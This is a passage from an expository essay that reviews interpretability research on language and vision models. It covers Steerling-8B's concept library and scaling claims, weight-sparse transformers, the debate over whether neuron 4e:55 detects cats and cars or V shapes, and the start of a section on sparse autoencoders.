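StreamingLLM is the clearest success. The attention weights gave a reason to keep the first four tokens, which a programmer might otherwise have kept only by luck, and the method follows directly from that reason. However, it changes how a finished model runs, not how developers build one. For gated attention, Qiu and colleagues first compared variants and then looked inside the model to explain why the best one worked. The inspection was still useful because it showed that the attention sinks had disappeared, which led them to test long texts, where the gate helped most. They also credit a 2023 study in which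 Bondarenko and colleagues added gates to reduce extreme attention weights and make models easier to compress.

Lillicrap and Kording's statement reasonably described the field in 2019, but it no longer holds. Their advice to concentrate on architectures and learning rules has held up better. The designs of H3 and StreamingLLM drew on facts about what attention does with any text, and neither required knowing how a particular network represents a concept such as balloons.

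The useful ideas were also not human-level concepts like "dog" or "deception". "Copy the token that followed last time" describes a mechanism, and researchers had to invent the names "induction head" and "attention sink". The line-break experiment even counts against interpreting a network in terms of everyday meaning. These cases support studying the inside of networks, but they give little reason to look there for concepts people already have.

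Orgad and colleagues admit that architectures still improve largely by trial and error and that successes like the ones they describe are a small part of the literature. They cite a 2024 study which found that most papers that cite interpretability research don't credit it with any change to training, architecture or evaluation. Readers can learn little about the overall success rate from a list of successes, whether theirs or Sutton's four fields. To find out whether inspecting trained models saves designers time, researchers would also have to count the ideas that failed, and compare the overall results with what the same effort would have produced by trial and error.

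## Steerling-8B, a language model trained to use named concepts

H3 and StreamingLLM were based on facts about attention that had no everyday names. Other researchers start from concepts people already have and train a network to use them. Anyone persuaded by Sutton's history would expect such a network to perform worse, because having to use human ideas leaves it less free to find better ones.

### Concept bottlenecks

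The usual design comes from Koh and colleagues, who described it in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A concept bottleneck is a layer that makes a model's output pass through named, human-level concepts:

prediction = f(g(x))

If x is an X-ray, g scores each concept, such as "bone spurs", and f turns the scores into a rating of how severe the arthritis is. Since f uses only these scores, a doctor who disagrees with the score for bone spurs can correct it and get a new rating.

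Koh and colleagues' models made about as many errors as ordinary networks. They showed little sign of the accuracy loss that critics usually expect because a short list of expert concepts leaves out useful information in the picture. Networks that learned to predict the concepts as an extra task, but didn't have to base their answer on them, made even fewer errors. The concept labels therefore helped in training even without a bottleneck, although only the bottleneck lets a doctor make corrections.

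Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, questioned whether the scores mean what their labels suggest. Tools for interpreting a model after training showed no link between the concepts and anything meaningful in the images. Such tools have flaws, as saliency maps did, but concept leakage is a plausible cause of the mismatch. If extra information in a concept's score lowers the final error, training tends to put it there, so a score labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender.

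Early methods were also impractical because they needed concept labels for every training example. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), models trained on pictures and text together later removed this requirement for images. A language model's training text can run to trillions of tokens, so a concept bottleneck for language also needs automated labelling.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs, a San Francisco startup, built Steerling-8B and released it in February 2026. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* reports that the company's chief executive, Julius Adebayo, co-wrote a 2018 paper on the unreliability of saliency maps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) later described the model in full. It is a diffusion language model with about eight billion weights, which means that it learned by filling in hidden tokens and writes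 by filling in blocks of 64 tokens.

The team made its concept library, Atlas, in three stages:

1. It cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. An existing language model, Mistral-Small, gave each passage 10 to 15 tags on average, covering things like topic, purpose and tone.
2. A program sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters. The team discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had Mistral-Small name the rest, and merged near-duplicates.
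3. The team trained a smaller network on 2.3 million of the tagged passages and used it to label all the training text, about 11 billion passages.

The final list has 33,732 entries. About 33,606 describe content, 80 describe tone, 38 mark references to demographic groups, and eight concern what the team calls alignment.

To check whether the content concepts made sense to people, the team showed nine annotators the words most characteristic of each of 100 concepts. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and judged 17% incoherent or noisy. In a second test, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing the names' source. Names written by the language model Mistral-Small averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for names of similar but wrong concepts.

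The labels on individual passages are rougher. Mistral-Small, which had also written the tags, was again the judge, and it gave the labelling network's choices on new passages an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means a concept is moderately present. When people rated samples from the first two stages, they gave scores about 0.4 higher than Mistral-Small did, so its scores were probably not too high. Still, Steerling-8B learned its concepts from fairly noisy labels, and most of the human-level concepts came from an ordinary language model whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

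### How the model splits a score

Just before a language model predicts a token, its internal activity at that position is a long list of numbers called the hidden state. A final layer multiplies these numbers by weights to give every possible token a score. Guide Labs put its concept module between the two. The module splits the hidden state into three parts:

hidden state = named part + unnamed part + remainder

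The named part is a sum over the concepts in the library, with each concept's learned direction multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The unnamed part works the same way with 101,196 more directions, which are unlabeled. The remainder is whatever these two parts don't account for. After the later stages of training, the model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position.

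The final layer only multiplies and adds, so each token's score splits into the same parts. Suppose the model is completing "The striker scored a", and only two tokens are possible. Each concept's contribution to a token's score is its activation multiplied by how much its direction raises or lowers that score.

| Part | Activation | Effect on "goal" | Effect on "cake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named: football | 0.9 | 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.70 | 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45 |
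| Named: cooking | 0.1 | 0.1 × (−1.0) = −0.10 | 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.20 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.60 | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.50 |
| Remainder | | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Total score | | 3.50 | 0.50 |

Softmax turns these scores into a 95% chance of "goal". If a user sets "football" to zero, the scores become 0.80 and 0.95, and the chance of "goal" falls to 46%. The split is exact, so the user can calculate this effect in advance.

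The three parts always add up to the original hidden state because Guide Labs defined the remainder as the hidden state minus the other two. When the finished model runs normally, the module therefore doesn't restrict what reaches the final layer, unlike the bottleneck of Koh and colleagues. Any pressure to use the concepts has to come from training. The team randomly dropped out the remainder, rewarded the model for predicting the concept labels, and penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts. For part of the training, it also replaced the model's own concept activations with the correct labels, which makes leakage harder.

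The labels apply to whole passages, so the training program has to combine activations from many tokens:

chance that the passage contains the concept = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)...(1 − kₙ)

If three tokens have activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. One strong activation is enough to make the result high, so the model can learn which words express a concept without a label on each word.

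Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* goes too far in saying that the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The team's main measure of how much the concepts matter, concept contribution, was 0.876 for the model before instruction tuning, but it counts named and unnamed concepts together. In the toy example, the named concepts add 2.6 to the score for "goal", the unnamed one adds 0.6 and the remainder adds 0.3, so the contribution is 3.2/3.5, or 91%. It would still be 91% if the named concepts had added 0.6 and the unnamed one 2.6.

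Some unnamed directions have meanings that people can recognise. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the company's examples include British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters. The remainder is harder to defend. When the team removed it in a smaller trial, the model's performance dropped so much that they put it back. This confirms the usual objection to concept bottlenecks, and it comes from a team with good reason to hope the objection was wrong. A strict bottleneck reduced performance too much even with 101,196 unlabelled concepts to help.

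### What the named concepts explain

In a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, a critic worried that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The arithmetic partly answers this, because an active concept does change the scores, by exactly the amount the split gives. But the split starts at the hidden state, after an ordinary transformer has done most of the computation. The table shows that "football" raised the score for "goal", but not why the activation of "football" was 0.9.

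Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. The limit would matter in a case like the one in Pittsburgh, because a doctor might learn that a concept such as "respiratory disease" had raised the score of the word "discharge", but not whether the layers below had treated asthma as protective.

The library's contents also limit its use for safety. More than 99% of its entries describe what a passage is about or how its author wrote it. If a model lies about a football match, the most active concept may well be "football", because the passage is still about football. A deception label derived from text would have a similar problem, since it might be active on an honest article about fraud.

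### Turning a concept up or down

To steer Steerling-8B toward a concept, a user adds the concept's direction to the hidden state at each position the model has yet to fill, from a chosen layer upward:

new hidden state = hidden state + γ × direction

The program sets γ so that every concept has the same maximum effect on the score of any token. A negative γ turns the concept down, but this can also raise the scores of tokens that the concept had been lowering. In the toy example, removing "football" raised the score for "cake" from 0.50 to 0.95 for this reason alone. When the team subtracted a concept for academic publishing, unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. The program therefore also lowers the scores of tokens that the concept favours and leaves the others alone in that step.

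Steering often failed after the main training run, even though a model built around concepts should be easy to steer. Roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the team steered toward them. Training had not included any added directions, so the team introduced short phases in which the model had to respond to one.

A language model then scored the steered texts from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed the concept and for quality. Before the extra training, steering averaged 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality over 72 concepts. Putting the concept's name and description in the prompt, which needs no concept library or access to the model's internals, gave 0.91 and 1.59, so the concept was less clear but the text was much better. The extra training raised the steering scores to 1.25 and 1.06. On a combined measure that penalises a low score on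 either, steering reached 1.148, about level with the 1.156 from prompting the earlier model.

### The scaling experiment

Madsen and colleagues' more ambitious claim is that the concept module imposes only a small, fixed cost as models grow. They compared four families of models: ordinary ones that predict the next token, diffusion models, and each of these with the module added. For each family they set four compute budgets and trained four to six sizes of model on each budget, giving the larger models less text so that the total computation stayed about the same. They took the lowest point of a curve through the results as the best loss for that budget, where loss is the average of −log(probability given to the correct token). Then they fitted two formulas:

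best loss = a × C^α

loss = floor + A / P^p + B / D^q

C is the computation, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data.

| Family | Exponent α (90% interval) | Floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
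| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

A more negative exponent means that the loss falls faster as computation grows. The line through the results for models with concepts is too steep, because the smallest of these models are unusually bad for their size. The library stays the same size in every model, so it makes up about 89% of the weights in the smallest one and only 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues therefore don't believe that a large enough model would do better with the module than without it, even though the table shows models with concepts improving faster and approaching a lower floor.

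This explanation also undermines the claim that the module carries a fixed performance penalty. If the burden of the library distorts the slope, we can't use the slope to estimate the penalty at scales where that burden is negligible. Calling the difference a fixed offset is confusing in any case, because the offset is in the exponent. Changing α from −0.060 to −0.070 makes a 7% difference to the loss over a thousandfold increase in computation, and a larger difference beyond that. The results are compatible with no penalty, a small one or a moderate one at large scale.

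The compute budgets that Madsen and colleagues list for their experiment span a factor of about 17 for the ordinary models and 31 for those with concepts, though they describe the range as three orders of magnitude. Training Steerling-8B took about 7.6 × 10²² operations, almost 250 times the largest budget for models with concepts. The biggest models from the leading companies probably use thousands of times more compute than Steerling-8B.

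Madsen and colleagues tested the forecast at 8B. The second formula, fitted only to the small models, predicted a loss of 2.61, and the simpler formula predicted about 2.25. Steerling-8B's actual loss was 2.72. The second formula's error of 0.11 is respectable for such a large extrapolation, but the formula was not tightly constrained, because the loss floor for this family could lie anywhere between 0.14 and 2.47. The test shows that the loss of models with concepts is fairly predictable. Measuring how much the concept module raises the loss would take a second 8B model, trained on the same text without the module.

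The module also becomes a small share of a large model only if the library stops growing. Each named concept in Steerling-8B needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, so the whole library takes about 276 million weights. Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. A million named concepts would need about 8.2 billion weights in the same design, as many as the entire current model. They could compress the lists, as they already do for the unnamed concepts, but they would then need to measure any loss from compression too.

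They also report that the concepts improve with scale. Larger models predicted the labels better, relied less on the remainder, and had concept directions that favoured more fitting words. Results for the separation between named and unnamed concepts were mixed. On this measure, where lower is better, Steerling-8B scored 1.55 before instruction tuning, which was better than the 2.16 predicted from compute alone but worse than the 0.62 predicted from weights and data separately. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to answer requests, then raised the score to 2.86.

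### Benchmark results against other models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The columns below average different sets of tests, seven for the base models and six for the instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
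| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | not included |
| LLaDA 8B (also a diffusion model) | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

As a base model, Steerling-8B scored about 6 percentage points below the average of the others, roughly the 10% gap that Madsen and colleagues report. After instruction tuning, the gap was about 12 points, or a quarter of the others' average. Steerling-8B's lead over the LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B base models comes entirely from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which it scored 44.4% against their 13.1% and 17.4%. Without GSM8K, both are slightly ahead. Steerling-8B scored 14.0% on GSM8K before the team trained it further with more mathematics, so its lead is probably due more to data than to concepts.

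The weak results aren't good evidence against concepts either. Madsen and colleagues list several training mistakes unrelated to the library. They hid too many tokens late in training, and the model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell by about a quarter from its peak. They also trained on too little code and mathematics. A comparison between models that differ in data, training schedule and computation can't isolate the effect of one component.

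Independent results would help, particularly because Guide Labs sells the approach, but there seem to be none so far. An engineer at Classmethod ran the finished model on a desktop machine, which shows that the release works but doesn't test the scaling claims. Guide Labs' public software only runs the model, and the company asks anyone interested in training it to get in touch. An outside group could still write its own version from the published equations. A useful start would be to train two models of one or two billion weights on the same text, one with the module and one without.

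### Sparse weights without a list of concepts

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make language models easier to interpret without choosing concepts in advance. They trained transformers in which most weights had to be exactly zero. Each unit then has few connections, so fewer routes through the network can contribute to a given answer.

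For a set of simple tasks, the researchers pruned each model to the smallest circuit (a group of units and connections) that could still do the task. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. When they removed a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task fell severely, so the model needs those units for the task.

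A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights. Its tests suggest that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Lillicrap and Kording could reply that a long list of explained weights is not a compact description, and that circuits for simple tasks are the easy cases. But a reader can follow such a circuit from input to output, whereas Steerling-8B's named concepts explain only the final step.

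Sparse models need far more computation than their number of working weights suggests. If only one weight in a thousand can be nonzero, a model with 10 million working weights needs a grid of 10 billion positions, and ordinary AI chips save little time on zeros scattered through a grid. Gao and colleagues matched their models on loss, so the factor of 16 leaves out this extra computation. They also trained sparse models together with "bridges", simple maps that convert a sparse model's internal activity into that of an existing ordinary model and back. If bridges work well on harder tasks, researchers could study a readable model alongside the efficient one people use, without having to replace it.

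The effect of interpretability on performance and computation therefore depends on how much of the model has to be readable. Guide Labs could add names to the last step with little effect on either because it left the layers below alone and kept a remainder for everything the concepts missed. Its trial without the remainder and OpenAI's sparse models required more of the model to be readable, and both led to worse performance or more computation.

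## One vision neuron and two descriptions of it

Guide Labs and OpenAI changed how they trained their models partly because the neurons (single units) of ordinary networks seemed too tangled to interpret. The best-known example is a neuron in an image network. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped make it famous wrote that he and his colleagues had misinterpreted it.

### Cat faces and car fronts

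Neuron 4e:55 is unit 55 in one of the later layers of InceptionV1, a network Google built in 2014 to label photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the neuron as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

They relied partly on a method that *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly alters the picture so that the neuron responds more strongly:

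new picture = old picture + step × (change in the neuron's activity per unit change in each pixel)

This method changes the picture and keeps the weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights to suit the pictures. The pictures for 4e:55 contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron was not detecting a feature common to cats and cars.

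That became the standard reading. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* explains that, as far as anyone can tell, the neuron just happened to get two unrelated features. Anthropic (2023) also used this neuron to illustrate polysemantic neurons, which respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. If many neurons are like this, naming them one by one won't explain much, because someone who sees 4e:55 active can't tell whether the network has found a cat or a car.

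### Five concepts in two neurons

The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the idea with five concepts and two neurons. In the version below, each concept is a point on a circle, 72 degrees from the next, and the two neurons give the point's horizontal and vertical position.

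| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Cat face | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Car front | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Violin | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Bridge | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activity by that neuron's number in the concept's row and adds the results. A picture of a cat face gives 1.00 for "cat face", 0.31 each for "snow" and "car front", and −0.81 each for the other two. If the layer discards everything below 0.5, only "cat face" remains, and the same threshold works for the other four concepts.

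For an image of a car in the snow, the two rows add up to 0.19 for neuron A and 0.59 for neuron B. This gives 0.62 for "cat face" and only 0.19 each for "car front" and "snow", so the layer wrongly indicates a cat and fails to indicate the car or the snow. Superposition therefore works well only if most concepts are absent most of the time. With thousands of neurons, the overlaps can be much smaller, and the layer can represent far more features than it has neurons.

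Neuron B responds to cat faces and car fronts only because those two points happened to land in the upper half of the circle. Researchers understood neuron 4e:55 in the same way. Their main response was to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the overlapping features.

But a mixed neuron doesn't prove superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two concepts, with "cat" stored as (0.7, 0.7) and "car" as (0.7, −0.7). The concepts don't interfere, yet the first neuron responds to both. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* therefore distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons, from superposition, which is a claim about how the network stores features.

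### The V shape

Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 15, 2026) argues that the field misread its main examples of superposition. He opened the familiar grid of cat and car pictures and, for the first time, spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might have in common. He decided it was a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle.

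The neuron also responds to other V shapes. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* lists the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds flames and fox faces. Round shapes inhibit it. According to the Hindustan Times, it doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

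Cammarata revised the essay on October 30. HeadTopics reports that the new version makes clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The two descriptions now agree more closely on what activates the neuron, but they disagree about why those things share it. If superposition is right, cats and cars share the neuron by accident, and another training run might have paired cats with violins. The V shape better explains the pool table and the train, but it doesn't explain the whiskers and fur in the 2020 pictures, and it fits cat legs less obviously.

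Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing starts detecting related things as training continues. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily call it a mixture. A person can link almost any two things through enough intermediate steps, but training records make the idea testable, because they can show whether "diy" appeared before "do it yourself", as the idea predicts.

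His other evidence from image networks is probably more important than the V shape. *Zoom In* presented a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that nothing in the later layers reads that combination and he knows of no other published example.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but in the improved version he judges 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small networks, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while in the large ones the kinds had separate neurons. Superposition predicts instead that a network with too few neurons will use the same neuron for unrelated things.

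If these results hold up, they support both sides of the wider dispute. People who want to read networks would have neurons with recognisable meanings, but engineers made the network readable by accident, through architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn.

### Counts from language models

Cammarata makes the same claim about language models, with preliminary figures.

| Model | What he counted | Result |
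|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | Neurons interpretable by the most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |
| Kimi K3 | Not specified | "similar results" |

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. Neurons in many recent language models multiply two numbers, so they can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Cammarata counts the two ends separately. Of the remaining poles in Qwen3-32B, about 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% were not yet understood.

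Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the essay and the reactions to it, points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The models, tools and standards all differ. Counting poles also makes a high figure easier to reach, because a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81% of neurons are clean at both poles. The two figures for GPT-2 XL are a fairer comparison because the model is the same. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way, which is small compared with the uncertainty about what counts as one meaning.

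Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and writes that the percentage depends on how one treats weak activations and closely related ideas. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He had taken the figure out at one point, but early reviewers felt lost without a rough number. He calls it "highly speculative" that neurons are most of what interpretability needs.

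Christopher Potts, who defends interpretability against its sceptics, objected that the essay offers no rigorous evaluation. Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire have since supplied part of one. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its blocks of neurons. They had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions, then tested the descriptions in three ways:

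1. A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
2. The researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activity with values that a model had guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
3. A model wrote new text from the description, and the text activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

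These are much better evidence than a person's impression of a grid of pictures. But they mostly concern strong activity, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. An earlier study of language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), also found clear examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition.

### From neurons to circuits

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely. According to the Hindustan Times, he also worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. In his joking example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The number of possible combinations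 makes this a serious problem. The pneumonia team would have had to check 1,035 pairs of variables. The 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs, and most computations involve far more than two neurons.

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, raises the related objection that researchers have to study the circuits that neurons form before they can explain what a model does. (HeadTopics attributes this point to Nanda.) In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a method for tracing such circuits directly through neurons. They found that describing a model's computations takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features.

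Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous critic inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. So a larger model may have neurons that are easier to name but still need a larger circuit, and therefore a longer explanation, for each prediction. The loss is also an average, which could hide large errors on the rare inputs that matter for safety.

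In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic judge whether a neuron is mixed by what it adds to the model's output, rather than only by what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs had missed this. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

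Whether "John" is one concept is debatable. The hacker's tool and the evangelist share only the name, so an auditor would learn little from seeing the neuron active. Nanda's complaint about loose definitions applies here too.

### Telling a discovered concept from a fitted one

People are good at finding a theme after the fact, which is also a problem for neuroscientists studying animal brains. In the Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, Binxu Wang of Harvard's Kempner Institute warns that it can be "a trap" to see a neuron respond to a cat and call it a cat neuron, because researchers choose the test pictures by their own visual intuitions. She and Carlos Ponce instead used the recorded neurons' responses to shape the pictures. This makes them more likely to find what a neuron responds to most strongly, but a person still has to describe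 the result.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a neuron that tracks entropy, roughly the physicist's measure of disorder. An observer who has never heard of entropy sees the neuron respond to both heat and the mixing of two gases, and wrongly concludes that it is polysemantic.

For 4e:55, the most useful pictures are those on which the two descriptions disagree.

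| Picture | "Cat faces and car fronts" predicts | "V shapes" predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cat or car with a V shape | Strong response | Strong response |
| Cat or car without one | Strong response | Weak response |
| V shape in something else | Weak response | Strong response |
| Neither | Weak response | Weak response |

The pool table and the bullet train belong in the third row, and they favour the V shape. Pictures for the second row could include a round-faced cat or a car photographed head-on. Someone who hasn't seen the neuron's responses should choose the pictures and decide in advance which ones contain a V. Otherwise the meaning of "V" can be adjusted to fit the results. A dobermann has a long, wedge-shaped head, so someone who knew only that the neuron responds to "pointed" things might well have expected it to respond to a dobermann.

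The same consideration weakens the 95% result in Goodfire's companion paper. Random text is an easy comparison because most of it has nothing to do with the neuron. The description "cat faces and car fronts" would probably also separate the pictures that most activate the neuron from random ones quite well. The simulation test is harder to pass with a merely convenient description.

Researchers could also measure how often people find a theme where none exists. They could combine the pictures that most strongly activate two randomly chosen neurons, mix these false neurons with real ones, and ask volunteers to describe them all without knowing which are which. If the volunteers found a convincing theme in half of the false neurons, finding one in a real neuron would be weak evidence that the theme is real. Researchers could also retrain the network several times from different random weights.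 If cats and cars share a neuron because of a V shape, a similar pairing should appear in many of the new networks, whereas accidental pairings should mostly change.

Using a description to control a model is a stronger test than using it to sort examples. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what made them fire and what they contributed to the output, then used them for steering. The neurons worked about as well as trained steering methods, which would be surprising if the descriptions did not reflect what the neurons do. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

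### Networks without class-selective neurons

Even if most neurons have a nameable meaning, a network may not need them to have one. Ari Morcos and colleagues tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) by switching off neurons in image networks and measuring how much accuracy fell. Neurons that responded mainly to one class, such as "cat neurons", were no more important than neurons with confusing responses. A researcher who studied only the easily named neurons would have missed much of what the networks relied on.

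Leavitt and Morcos went further in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) and changed the training objective. They measured each neuron's class selectivity as

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is its average response to its favourite class and r its average response to all the others. A neuron that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. The training program then minimised

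total error = classification error − α × average selectivity

so a positive α encourages class-selective neurons and a negative α discourages them.

Discouraging neurons that each stand for one class raised the accuracy of ResNet18, a standard image network, by over 2% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. On CIFAR-10, a simpler set with ten classes, a smaller network could lose more than half of its selectivity with no loss of accuracy, and nearly all of it with a drop of about 2%. Encouraging selectivity made every network worse, which supports the view that the representation should be left to training.

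But a neuron can have a meaning without being class-selective. A V-shape neuron responds to foxes, flames and trains, so it scores low on class selectivity, but people can still say what it detects. Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata as finding more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Leavitt and Morcos showed that networks can work without neurons for "cat", but not that they can work without neurons that people could describe in terms other than the names of objects.

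### New words for machine concepts

Cammarata suggests asking how one would describe a neuron without using groups of nouns. For some neurons, the description is a clumsy phrase. His example is righteousness about a bargain purchase that works better than the expensive alternative. He expects "deception" to be a useful first label, but one that hides finer parts that researchers will find only by looking.

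John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose a remedy in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and conclude that the two need new shared words. A good word should be general enough to reuse and precise enough to be informative. Some words would teach a human concept to a machine, and others would name a machine's concept for people.

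To make such a word, they add it to a language model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. Every other weight stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. In their two demonstrations, one new word lets a user control the length of the model's answers, and another makes the answers more varied when the user samples several.

Both demonstrations work in the easier direction, from people to the model. People already understand length and variety, and the new words helped the model apply these concepts more reliably. The chess grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero are better evidence that a concept can pass from a machine to people, although they learned from example positions rather than words.

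In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain what the new words meant. They then replaced the word in the prompt with the explanation and checked whether it had the same effect. This tests a description without relying on how plausible it sounds. Some explanations that passed contained what they call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that seem to people unrelated to the concept but change the model's behaviour in much the same way.

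## Sparse autoencoders compared with simpler methods

Researchers built sparse autoencoders mainly because of superposition, and the tool became very popular in interpretability after 2023. Cammarata now doubts that reason. By the time he wrote his essay, sparse autoencoders had already performed worse in several comparisons than methods that needed much less compute, and a leading team that had invested heavily in them had largely turned to other work.

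### The formula and a toy example

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a direction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form, which is roughly

z = f(E × x + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + zₘdₘ + c

error = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + ... + zₘ)

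Here x is the model's activity at one token, the d's are the dictionary entries, and the z's are how active each entry is. The function f turns negative values into zero. Training sets E, b, c and the d's without being given a list of concepts to look for. The first part of the error measures how far the reconstruction x̂ is from x. The second part penalises activity in the dictionary, and λ sets the balance between the two.

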